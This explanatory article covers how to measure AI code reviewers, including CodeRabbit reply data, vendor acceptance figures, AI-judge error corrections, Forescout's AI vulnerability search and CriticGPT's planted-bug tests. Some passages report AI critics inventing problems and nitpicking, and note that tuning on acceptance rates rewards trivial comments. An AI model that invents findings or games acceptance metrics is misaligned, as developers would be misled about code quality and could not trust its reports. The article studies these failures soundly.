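CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, was the most installed code-review app on GitHub's marketplace as of March 2026. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) used developers' written replies to CodeRabbit as labels. They searched GitHub for pull requests between the tool's release in September 2023 and September 2025 in which someone had addressed it by name. They kept 239 projects that used popular languages and permissive licences and had more than 20 such pull requests. In those projects, CodeRabbit had left 332,693 comments on specific pieces of code, and developers had replied to 31,073 of them.

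Lin and colleagues used developers' replies rather than later edits as labels because a developer may promise to fix something in another pull request, which a search for edits would miss. They read 297 comments with the code and replies, and sorted the replies into categories. They describe this sample as 10% of the data, but it is about 1%. GPT-5.1 labelled the rest, and its agreement with the hand-made labels was a kappa of 0.74. If the sample had the same mix of acceptances, discussions and rejections as the full set, that kappa means the labels matched on about 86% of comments, so roughly one label in seven is disputable.

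| Developer's response | Comments | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion | 11,297 | 36.4% |
| Raised it with a colleague | 2,276 | 7.3% |
| Rejected: no real problem | 7,570 | 24.4% |
| Rejected: deliberate trade-off | 4,141 | 13.3% |
| Rejected: personal preference | 3,204 | 10.3% |
| Rejected: outside the scope of the change | 1,763 | 5.7% |
| Rejected: already dealt with | 822 | 2.6% |

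The five kinds of rejection add up to 56.3%. That may be somewhat too high, because the instructions to GPT-5.1 made rejection the default. A reply counted as acceptance only if the developer agreed or meant to act, and as discussion only if they tagged another person. A reply asking CodeRabbit "are you sure?" would therefore have counted as a rejection.

Lin and colleagues count 42% of the rejected comments as valid but unwanted, either because the developer had taken a shortcut deliberately or as a matter of taste. In one case CodeRabbit recommended error handling for a new function, and the developer answered that none was intended during the prototype phase. Another rejected comment was wrong. CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop in code that loads a list page by page, but the developer explained that the server determines when the pages run out.

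The precision of these 31,073 comments therefore depends on which ones count as correct. It is 36% if only comments the developer accepted count, 60% if valid but unwanted comments also count, and 76% if all comments count except those about problems that don't exist. All three figures rely on the developers' replies being accurate.

Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years. The current version of CodeRabbit may therefore well do better than 36%, although the rise could also reflect a change in the mix of developers who reply.

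### The comments without replies

Only 9.3% of CodeRabbit's comments had a reply. Write r for that share, p for the acceptance rate among comments with a reply, and s for the unknown rate among those without one. The acceptance rate for all comments is

r·p + (1 − r)·s.

If developers accepted none of the 301,620 comments they left unanswered, the overall acceptance rate is 11,297 / 332,693, or 3.4%. If they accepted all of them, it is (11,297 + 301,620) / 332,693, or 94.1%. Also counting the discussed comments as accepted would raise the upper limit to 94.7%. Statisticians call these worst-case bounds because they require no assumptions about the missing answers.

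The gap between the bounds is 1 − r, or about 91 percentage points. Collecting ten times as many comments would not narrow it unless developers replied to a larger share of them. A conventional confidence interval around 36.4% would be about one point wide, but it would reflect only sampling error among comments with replies, which is a trivial part of the uncertainty.

Either end could be closer to the truth. A developer who agrees with a comment can just fix the code, while one who disagrees has a reason to explain, which would mean that the comments without replies did better than 36%. But a developer who considers the tool useless also has little reason to reply. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found many cases of this second kind of silence. It studied 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on Python projects, and of the 15,652 that nobody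 had marked as resolved, only 1,056 had a reply. Replies alone therefore don't show how often silence means agreement and how often it means indifference.

### The same word, different denominators

Published figures for other reviewers aren't directly comparable with CodeRabbit's 36.4% because they are ratios of different quantities. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest of these figures, a "signal ratio" for 98 pull requests that only bots had reviewed and that were closed without a merge.

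| Reviewer | Figure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 36.4% | Comments whose reply accepts the suggestion | Comments with a reply |
| Codex, inside OpenAI | 52.7% | Comments that the author addressed with a code change | All its comments |
| Codex, reactions | Over 80% | Positive reactions | All reactions |
| Anthropic's Code Review | Under 1% | Findings that someone marked incorrect | All findings |
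| Copilot, Python projects | 72.9% | Comments in threads marked as resolved | All its comments |
| Cursor, Python projects | 67.2% | Same | Same |
| Codex, Python projects | 54.8% | Same | Same |
| Copilot, abandoned pull requests | 19.8% | Comments with keywords for critical or important problems | All comments on the pull request, averaged over 24 pull requests |

Copilot's two figures, 72.9% and 19.8%, are compatible because "resolved" only means that somebody clicked a button to close the thread, which a developer can do after fixing the problem or deciding to ignore it. Some projects require every thread to be closed before a merge, which would raise the resolution rate regardless of the quality of the feedback. The rate can also miss accepted feedback. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved threads that had replies and found that the developer had accepted the feedback in 114 of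 them but never closed the thread.

The signal ratio, by contrast, depends on the subject of a comment, so a mistaken claim that the code will crash counts as signal, while a correct remark about a misleading name probably doesn't. In 60.2% of the abandoned pull requests the ratio was 30% or lower, and Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noise contributes substantially to abandonment. But they calculated the ratio only for abandoned pull requests. Without the same figure for the 127 merged pull requests that only bots had reviewed, we can't tell whether noise contributed to abandonment.

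Anthropic reports that engineers mark under 1% of findings "incorrect" and cites this as a sign that they largely agree with the findings. That conclusion depends on how many findings engineers mark, which the company does not report. If they mark one finding in 50, nearly half of the marks could be "incorrect" and the figure would still be under 1%. Calculated the same way, Tricorder's rate was 0.05%, while its own measure gave about 5%. OpenAI's share of positive reactions has the opposite problem because it leaves out every comment that got no reaction, and the company doesn't say how many comments that was.

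OpenAI's 52.7% has a better denominator because it includes the comments that authors ignored. The numerator is less clear because, as Trębacz and colleagues note, authors often made the change with help from Codex. The same underlying model may therefore have written both the comment and the fix, and a person may have done little more than approve it. On pull requests written entirely by Codex, 46% of comments led to a change, compared with 53% on pull requests written by people.

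Martian, an AI research company, measures many tools in this way at once. Its public benchmark has an offline part with a fixed answer key and an online part that uses new pull requests, because tools may have seen older ones in training (*Code Review Benchmark*). CodeAnt AI, which sells a reviewer itself, describes online precision as the share of a tool's comments that lead to a code change. In March 2026, CodeRabbit announced that it had come first with an F1 score of 51.2% on more than 300,000 pull requests (Nakatsugawa, 2026, *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得*). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), so a score of 51.2% is possible with any precision from 34% upwards. It is therefore consistent with the 36.4% but doesn't confirm it.

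A review bot's score can depend heavily on how pull requests without comments are counted. OpenHands, which makes coding agents, has a language model check which of its review bot's suggestions ended up in the merged code. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) explains that a pull request on which the bot made no suggestions counts as perfect precision. Suppose a bot makes no suggestions on 90 pull requests and two on each of 10 others, and developers adopt half of them. Its precision is 50% over all suggestions but 95% averaged over pull requests. OpenHands also reports recall, which is the bot's share of all the suggestions that people adopted. This figure leaves out any bug that neither the bot nor a human reviewer noticed.

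### Correct findings ignored, wrong ones obeyed

Even a complete record of what developers did would not show how many findings were right. Let v be the share of findings that are valid, and suppose developers act on valid findings with probability g and on invalid ones with probability h. The acceptance rate is

A = v·g + (1 − v)·h.

OpenAI's 52.7% acceptance rate doesn't determine how many findings are valid. If developers act on 80% of valid findings and no invalid ones, 66% of findings are valid. If they also act on 40% of the invalid ones, only 32% are valid. If they act on 60% of valid findings and 10% of invalid ones, 85% are valid. OpenAI does not publish how often developers act on valid findings or on invalid ones.

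g is probably well below 1. Luo and colleagues point out that fix rates favour problems that are easy to fix. Developers usually remove a password from the code because doing so is simple. But replacing a weak encryption algorithm may break another program that expects the old one, so a developer can agree with the warning and still leave the code unchanged for months.

Fix rates can also fall because developers have learned from a checker. One of Amazon's rules warns about file streams that a program opens and never closes. Of the 246 developers who got this warning, 142 (58%) fixed it in the same review. Later, 62 of the 246 changed relevant code again, and 48 of them got it right without a warning. The other 14 got a second warning, and only four of them (29%) fixed it. The fix rate halved largely because most of the developers who agreed with the rule no longer triggered it. The numbers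 are small, and Luo and colleagues don't present the experiment as statistically significant, but the mechanism would apply to any reviewer whose users learn from it.

Developers sometimes misjudge correct findings and reject them. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered that Codex was right only after an hour of investigation. She also found that experienced engineers hired from outside struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Developers who spend 30 seconds on a reply presumably make this mistake more often than she did.

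It is harder to say how often developers obey wrong findings, because none of these acceptance figures includes a check that the resulting edit was an improvement. It must happen, particularly when accepting is easier than arguing. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those that didn't. Part of that difference may be because the problems with ready-made changes were simpler. But accepting a change with one click also takes less thought than writing a fix, and Trębacz warns that people are already starting to rely on the reviewer as proof that code is safe.

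Authors would have made some edits without the bot's comment. They keep working on a pull request after they open it, they return to the same lines to fix failing tests, and a human reviewer may later raise the same problem. At OpenHands, the bot is almost always the first to review, so it gets credit even when a person would have made the same suggestion, and that person may never write the suggestion down.

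These errors matter more once a company uses acceptance to tune its reviewer. The easiest way to raise the acceptance rate is to comment more on trivial things. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, comments without explanation had the highest rate, 83.7%, and most of them concerned documentation, layout and naming.

Lin and colleagues used the replies differently. They trained small models to predict which of CodeRabbit's comments developers would reject, so that the tool could hide them. The best model had a precision of 68% and a recall of 87%. If developers would reject 56 of every 100 comments, this model would hide about 72, including 23 of the 44 that developers would have accepted or discussed. It would also learn to hide valid comments that developers tend to dismiss, some of which may be about shortcuts the team will regret.

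### Recorded reasons and withheld comments

Asking developers why they dismiss a comment separates some of these cases. Since August 2026, GitHub has let users who close one of Copilot's comments choose between "Addressed", "Won't fix" and "Incorrect". These labels distinguish a deliberate trade-off from a false alarm. But they still depend on the developer's judgement, and "Addressed" includes wrong suggestions that somebody followed. Giving a reason is also optional, so the problem of missing answers remains. Tricorder's buttons, which were also optional, got fewer than one click per 100 warnings.

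It would be better to ask developers about a small random sample of findings and press for answers. If a team asks about 400 random findings and gets 360 replies, the missing 10% leaves a gap of 10 percentage points between the worst-case bounds, and sampling error adds about five points on either side. That is far more informative than 332,693 comments with a reply rate of 9.3%. However, it means interrupting developers 400 times, and people who have to answer may click whatever is quickest. An independent expert could check the sampled findings instead, which costs more but does not rely on developers' opinions of their own code.

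To find out how many edits would have happened anyway, a team has to withhold some comments. The reviewer examines every pull request, but on a random half of them the system stores the findings without showing them. The team then checks in both halves whether the author made the change each finding called for. If authors did so for 53% of the findings shown and 20% of those withheld, the comments caused a change in about 33% of cases, and the other 20% would have happened anyway. With 500 findings in each half, treated as independent, the margin of error on the 33 points is about six points. GitHub has run experiments on Copilot's reviews in production, though for a different purpose.

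The randomisation should apply to whole pull requests, because an author who sees one comment may notice the problem behind a hidden one nearby. The main drawback is that some withheld findings will be real bugs, and some of those will reach users. A team could exempt security problems and anything the reviewer rates as critical, but then the result would not cover the findings that matter most. The team could instead show the withheld comments just before the merge, when the author and the human reviewers have finished. This still measures what people would have changed by themselves and lets fewer bugs through, but it delays the merge, and authors have to reopen work they considered done.

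Withholding measures how much influence a comment has, not whether it is right. A confident, mistaken comment that persuades people to change sound code would score well. Someone has to check the findings directly to catch such comments.

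## Forescout's 312 candidate flaws: checking findings by hand or with an AI judge

In a November 2026 study, *Finding Critical Infrastructure Bugs with Off-the-Shelf AI*, the security company Forescout checked every finding directly. It used AI to search for security flaws in ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Forescout searched existing code rather than reviewing proposed changes, but it had the same problem as a team with an AI reviewer because nobody had a complete list of the flaws.

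Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) describes three stages. Code scanners first looked for suspicious patterns using 32 rules the researchers had drawn from earlier investigations. AI agents built on Claude models then examined whether an attacker could reach the suspect code and exploit it. Finally, the system tried to run the software and produce a test that triggered the flaw, and researchers could guide it. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Validation took about another 80 hours and confirmed 99.

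The meaning of "confirmed" is less clear. Help Net Security attributes the 99 to testing and review, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* describes the 80 hours as manual validation. The 99 may include some flaws that were demonstrated by triggering them in running software and others that rest on an expert's opinion after reading the code. Some have further support, since 66 were new and the other 33 were therefore already on record, and several projects have issued fixes for flaws that Forescout reported.

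Forescout checked all 312 candidates and confirmed 99, or about 32%. This share has no sampling error as a description of this one search. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly 27% to 37%, matters only if we treat the 312 as a random sample of what the tool would find in similar software. Even then the interval is too narrow, because all the findings came from ten programs, and findings from the same program or scanning rule tend to be right or wrong together.

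Checking the candidate flaws took 80 hours, eight times as long as finding them. That is about 15 minutes per candidate, similar to what Tencent's developers need per alarm. Infosecurity Magazine gives a cost of $2.58 per finding, which is the $935 spent on automated code inspection divided by all 362 findings. Dividing by the 99 confirmed flaws instead gives $9.44. Neither figure includes the cost of checking. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports Forescout's estimate that the work would have taken nine months without AI, so the tool may well have saved a great deal of time.

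### Unconfirmed findings aren't always false

Many of the other 213 candidates (68%) were probably false, but some may have been real flaws that the checkers couldn't confirm. For example, a flaw might appear only on hardware that the team can't reproduce. Some of Forescout's targets were available only as compiled programs, which the tools first had to translate back into readable code. That translation introduces errors and causes false alarms, and it presumably makes real flaws harder to verify too.

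This problem is larger in firmware, the software built into devices. Finite State (2026), a security company, used AI to examine 35 firmware images and found 802 possible injection flaws that remained after a first round of triage. It demonstrated only 68 of them (8.5%) with a working attack. The company mentions difficulty emulating the devices, complicated conditions for running the code, and processor types that lack testing tools. Its headline figure of more than 140 demonstrated exploits also includes memory-corruption flaws, so dividing it by 802 would overstate the share of injection flaws demonstrated.

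It is better to sort findings into three groups. Of N findings, let C be the number that checkers confirm, R the number that they show to be wrong, and U the number that they can't settle. If the confirmations and refutations are correct, the worst-case bounds on precision are

C / N and (C + U) / N.

If Forescout's researchers had disproved 150 candidates and left 63 unsettled, for instance, the tool's precision would be between 32% and 52%. If they had disproved all 213, it would be 32%.

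According to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company's false-positive rate averaged roughly 30% and varied widely with the information the models received. If that rate is the share of findings that were wrong, precision was about 70%, more than twice Forescout's confirmed share. But the two companies' code, models and standards of proof differed, so the gap doesn't show which system was more accurate.

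### Checking a random sample

Forescout had a reason to check every candidate because it wanted to find the actual flaws. A team that only wants to know its reviewer's precision can check a much smaller random sample of findings. The share of valid findings in the sample is an estimate of the share among all findings. This requires no answer key because the checkers judge each finding separately and don't need to know what other flaws the code has.

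The team should first decide which version of the reviewer and which period to measure, and write down what counts as a valid finding. The definition matters because different ones put CodeRabbit's precision anywhere from 36% to 76%. The team then lists every finding from the period, including those that nobody answered, and has a program pick a random sample. The latest 100 findings might all come from one busy week on one project, though they would be easier to collect.

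Checkers need the code and the background that a good human reviewer would have. They should not see which tool made the finding, how severe the tool rated it or what the developer replied, because any of these could influence them. AI reviewers often have a recognisable style, so it helps to mix in comments from people and other tools. Two checkers independently label each finding as valid, invalid or impossible to settle, and a third person resolves disagreements. The team should report how often the first two agreed, because competent maintainers often disagree about the same code.

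If a share p of n sampled findings is valid, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 100 findings of which 70% are valid, this is 9 percentage points either way, so precision is probably between 61% and 79%. With 400 findings the margin is 4.5 points, and with 1,000 it is just under 3. Halving the margin takes four times as much work. Forescout could have checked a random 100 of its 312 candidates in about 26 hours and expected a result within 7.5 points of the full count. (The formula gives 9, but the margin shrinks when the sample is a third of the whole list.)

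The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all 100 findings are valid, it gives a margin of zero, although the reviewer surely makes some mistakes. A common rule of thumb is that when n checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n, or 3% here.

A team can check a larger share of the critical findings than of the others, as long as it corrects for this when estimating precision. Suppose 200 of 2,000 findings are critical, and the team checks 50 critical ones and 50 others. If 80% of the critical findings in the sample and 60% of the others are valid, 70% of the sample is valid. But critical findings are only a tenth of the total, so the reviewer's estimated precision is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 60%, or 62%.

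None of this measures recall, because the sample contains only what the reviewer reported. Forescout had to measure recall separately, using a list of 82 known vulnerabilities. Its system rediscovered 33 of them, or 40%. The system was better at finding memory errors in code that handles network traffic than at finding flaws in logic or design. The 40% could overstate the system's recall, since the researchers based the scanning rules on earlier investigations and had already studied seven of the ten stacks.

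### Replacing the checkers with an AI judge

Checking 400 findings by hand at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, or 200 if two people check each one. An AI judge can label thousands of findings with little human effort, but it makes mistakes that don't cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains how to correct for them.

Let θ be the true share of valid findings. The judge accepts a valid finding with probability q₁, its sensitivity, and rejects an invalid one with probability q₀, its specificity. The share of all findings that it accepts has the same form as the approval rate of METR's maintainers:

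p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives p = (1 − q₀) + θ·(q₀ + q₁ − 1), and therefore

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. METR's division by 0.68 is the special case in which specificity is 1.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and it accepts 70% of a reviewer's findings. The share that is actually valid is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or 0.30/0.55, which is about 55%. Of 1,000 findings, about 545 are valid, and the judge accepts 518 of those plus 182 of the 455 invalid ones, for a total of 700. This judge's acceptance rate overstates the reviewer's precision when less than about 89% of the findings are valid. Above 89%, it understates precision, because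 the judge rejects more valid findings than it accepts invalid ones.

The result depends heavily on the judge's specificity. The true share would be 44% if specificity were 0.50 instead of 0.60, and 62% if it were 0.70. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge accepts valid and invalid findings equally often, so its verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero. The formula can also give a negative share, such as −9% if this judge had accepted only 35% of the findings. The judge should accept 40% even if every finding is invalid, so a negative share would mean that the error rates are wrong for these findings or that the sample was unlucky.

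### The margin of error has to include the judge

A team estimates the judge's error rates by having people label some findings that the judge has also labelled. Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen findings and consider 60 valid and 40 invalid. The judge accepts 57 of the 60 and rejects 24 of the 40, so its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.60. The judge then labels another 1,000 findings and accepts 700.

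It would be wrong to report 70% with the usual margin of 3 points, and equally wrong to report 55% with that margin. The specificity of 0.60 comes from only 40 findings and could easily be 10 points off. Lee and colleagues therefore combine three sources of uncertainty. If the judge labels n findings, and people label m₁ valid and m₀ invalid ones, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

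[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

The first term is the usual sampling error, and the other two reflect uncertainty about the judge's specificity and sensitivity. All three grow when the judge is poor, because the denominator shrinks. With Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval in this example runs from about 39% to 69%. Having the judge label a million findings instead of 1,000 would narrow it by only one percentage point on each side, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

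Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with 200 human labels and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the ordinary interval almost never did, except at a few values where the judge's errors canceled out. They also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Those intervals were also reliable, but 18 to 27 points wide.

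They suggest choosing the mix of human labels to narrow the interval. After a pilot with about ten valid and ten invalid items, the team sets m₀/m₁ to roughly (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)). In the example, labelling about 55 invalid findings and 45 valid ones would reduce the margin by about a point. This is difficult in practice because nobody knows which findings are invalid before checking them.

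A more basic objection is that adding the judge's 1,000 verdicts and applying the Rogan–Gladen formula made the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. In the example, people found that 60 of 100 random findings were valid, which by itself gives an interval of 50% to 70%. The formula uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the 60%, which is direct evidence about the reviewer.

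Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge is worth using in this way. Even in the most favourable case, when half the items are valid, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right at least 85% of the time to meet it. None of the seven judges they tried on the chatbot comparisons met the condition, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on an easier benchmark.

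### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same labels. It takes the judge's average over many findings and adds the average amount by which people's labels differ from the judge's on the findings that both have labelled:

estimate = (judge's share over all findings) + (people's share − judge's share, over the labelled findings).

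In the example, people accepted 60 of the 100 labelled findings. The judge accepted 73, including 16 that people had rejected, so its acceptance rate was 13 points too high. It accepted 70% of the other 1,000 findings, and subtracting 13 points gives an estimate of 57%. The margin of error is about 9 points, slightly narrower than with the human labels alone.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
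|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 70% | 67–73% |
| 100 human labels alone | 60% | 50–70% |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Lee and colleagues' interval | 55% | 39–69% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 57% | 48–66% |

The method is reliable only if the labelled findings have the same mix of valid and invalid ones as the rest. Suppose people label findings from an older project where 90% are valid. The judge would accept 89.5% of those, so the correction would add half a point. On a new project where the judge accepts 70%, the corrected estimate would be 70.5%, although the true share is 55%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 55%, because it requires only that the judge's error rates be the same on both projects. Lee and colleagues choose it for this reason, and it makes sense when a team wants to reuse old labels.

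But the judge's error rates can also change. When a company improves its reviewer, the reviewer's most obvious mistakes will probably disappear first. The invalid findings that remain will be more plausible, and the judge will accept a larger share of them. The judge's specificity therefore falls, even though its model and instructions haven't changed. If the team keeps using the old specificity, the formula will overstate the new reviewer's precision. Prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice for a team that can draw a fresh random sample after each major update.

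### How many labels a judge can save

A judge's value depends on the correlation, ρ, between its verdicts and people's. A refined version of prediction-powered inference gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are unreliable. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, it cuts the number of human labels needed for a given margin of error by a fraction ρ². In the example ρ² is 0.37, so people are still needed, but 100 human labels with the judge give the same margin of error as about 158 without it.

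Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

Suppose 70% of a reviewer's findings are valid, and a judge is also right about 70% of them. A judge that accepted every finding would be that accurate, but its verdicts wouldn't help distinguish valid findings from invalid ones. The most informative judge with 70% accuracy would reject all the invalid findings and some of the valid ones. It would accept 40% of all findings, and ρ² would be 0.29, so it would save 29% of the labels. If the reviewer and the judge were both right 90% of the time, the judge could save at most 44%. This maximum approaches 50% as their accuracy rises together, but never reaches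 it.

This limit matters most for the best reviewers, because a company that has just built a reviewer better than any other model has no stronger model to judge it with. It could use the same model as both reviewer and judge, but the judge might accept findings for the same mistaken reasons the reviewer made them. An older or weaker judge can still help if it has something the reviewer lacked, such as the ability to run the code and try to trigger the bug. In the example, the judge was right on 81% of findings and the reviewer on 60%, so the limit doesn't apply, but the judge still saved only 37%.

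When labels are scarce and several judges are available, Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, recommends using the labels to learn how to combine all the judges rather than to find the best few. The study tested panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks in which judges choose the better of two answers. Li's method weights each judge's vote by its record on labelled examples and reverses the votes of judges that are usually wrong. It then converts the combined score into a probability that the answer is right. On one benchmark, the full panel needed 75 labels to reach the same level of error that the five most accurate judges reached with more than 300.

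The theory is sound, because extra votes from a judge with known error rates can't make the best possible estimate worse. But the size of the measured benefit is doubtful. On the JudgeBench benchmark, the full panel picked the wrong answer in about 26% of pairs before its score was converted into a probability. Li reports an average error score of 0.016 after the conversion, where the score for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Any pair on which the panel favours the wrong answer scores at least 0.69, so at most about 2% of pairs can still have been wrong. The conversion shouldn't improve accuracy that much. It could if the right answer had the same label in nearly every pair, because the conversion would then learn to favour that label regardless of the judges' votes. The 75-label figure is therefore weak evidence about how many labels a code-review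 team would need.

### Scoring reviews without reference comments

An AI judge labels one finding at a time. *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2024) tries to score a whole review, also without comparing it with a human-written one. A language model lists claims about what the code change does and what it might affect, and static analysers add possible problems. CRScore then compares each sentence of the review with each item on this list, using a model that measures how similar their meanings are.

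This produces three scores. Conciseness is the share of the review's sentences that match something on the list, comprehensiveness is the share of the list that the review covers, and relevance combines the two. These scores have the same form as precision, recall and F1, except that the answer key is the machine-made list.

Naik and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.54 between CRScore and people's ratings, the highest among the open-source measures they compared. That is enough to make it useful for comparing many versions of a reviewer without having people rate each one. The program checks whether a comment is about something on the list, not whether the comment is true, so CRScore doesn't measure correctness. "This lock is never released" and "this lock is released twice" are similar sentences, and a review could get credit for either. A correct comment about a bug that neither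 the language model nor the analysers found would lower the conciseness score. If the reviewer and the list-maker use similar models, they may miss the same bugs, so a review could score 100% for comprehensiveness and still miss the most serious problem in the change.

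## CriticGPT and Sashiko: testing a reviewer on bugs already known

To measure recall, as Forescout did with its list of known vulnerabilities, a team needs bugs it already knows about. It can plant them in the code or use old changes in which somebody later found a bug.

OpenAI planted bugs on a large scale for CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise ChatGPT's code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had contractors add subtle bugs to the code and describe each one as if they had caught it in code review (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). To make the bugs harder to find, the contractors tested each one on an AI critic and were supposed to keep only those it missed at least once in three tries.

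Other contractors reviewed the same code by hand. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically took about 50 minutes. Raters then compared four critiques at a time without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. The raters agreed more often about the planted bug than about the other questions, which is a major advantage of planting bugs. Checking whether a critique mentions a particular bug is easier than checking whether the critique is complete.

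ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the human reviewers did, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. A second test used mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own and a contractor had already noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in only 63% of those comparisons.

Neither set is a fair sample of ChatGPT's mistakes. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find, while the natural ones were relatively easy to find because somebody had already found them. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on planted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. A company that tunes its reviewer on planted bugs may therefore make it worse at finding other kinds.

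### Catching more bugs by inventing more

Both models invented problems and nitpicked much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. OpenAI used this tradeoff to adjust CriticGPT. For each piece of code, a program generated 28 candidate critiques, added a bonus to each one's quality score for every passage it criticised, and picked the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that were more complete but contained more false claims.

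A recall figure from planted bugs is easy to inflate, since a reviewer that complains about every line will mention nearly all the bugs. It should be reported with a precision figure from the same settings. People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as complete as those the model wrote alone, with fewer invented problems, mostly by deleting some of its comments.

### Estimating how many bugs remain

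Planted bugs can also give an estimate of how many natural bugs the code contains. This idea, called bug seeding, goes back to the software engineer Harlan Mills in the early 1970s. Suppose a team plants S bugs, and the reviewer finds s of them along with n natural bugs that people confirm. The reviewer's recall on planted bugs is s/S. If its recall on natural bugs is the same, the total number of natural bugs is

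N = n / (s/S) = n·S / s.

If a reviewer finds 30 natural bugs and 12 of the 20 planted ones, its recall is 60% and N, the estimated total number of natural bugs, is 30 × 20 / 12, or 50. So about 20 natural bugs remain.

This estimate is imprecise because the 60% comes from only 20 planted bugs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, which puts the total between 38 and 78 bugs. If the team planted 200 bugs and the reviewer found 120, the range would narrow to between 45 and 57. But planting 200 subtle bugs takes a lot of work, and someone has to make sure none of them ends up in the released software. The 30 natural findings also need checking, because if only 24 are real, the estimate falls from 50 to 40.

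A larger sample doesn't correct the estimate if planted bugs are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of planted bugs and 30 natural bugs. If it finds natural bugs at the same rate, there are 50 in total and it missed 20. If it finds only 30% of natural bugs, there are 100 and it missed 70. If it finds 90%, there are about 33 and it missed about three. CriticGPT's planted bugs were hard by design, so they could make a reviewer look worse than it is, while simple planted bugs make it look better.

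Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, tried to make planted bugs realistic by putting them in real pull requests. *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* describes its benchmark of 100 merged pull requests with 580 issues. A language model first broke some of each project's coding rules and then added one to three functional bugs per pull request. A final check looked for problems that had not been planted and added any it found to the answer key. Qodo's own tool came first among the eight tested, with an F1 score of 60.1%, so its precision and recall were both at least 43%.

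Each pull request contains one to three functional bugs, for a total of 100 to 300 among the 580 issues, so the score may depend more on coding rules than on bugs. Each pull request also has nearly six issues overall, probably far more than in daily work. That raises precision because a comment has more chances to match an issue, but any naturally occurring problems missing from the answer key lower it.

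### How different are planted and natural bugs?

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models on both synthetic and real bugs. They made 100 synthetic samples by inserting standard bugs, such as a missing null check or an off-by-one error, into eight code templates. They also collected 50 real bug-fix pull requests from projects such as React and Flask. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on the synthetic samples and 0.066 on the real ones, a drop of 92%. The other four models' scores fell by 94% to 99%.

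The real pull requests had a median of 117 lines, compared with five for the synthetic samples. Kumar and colleagues call size the dominant predictor of performance, but their data can't separate the effect of size from that of origin, because all 92 samples under 10 lines were synthetic and all 48 over 50 lines were real.

The labels differed too. A program had inserted each synthetic bug, so its location was certain. For the real pull requests, the researchers treated every section of code that the fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. They acknowledge that some of these changes may only reorganise code without altering what it does. They don't say whether the models reviewed the code before the fix or the fix itself. If the models reviewed the fix, the bug was already gone, and a good reviewer should not have reported it.

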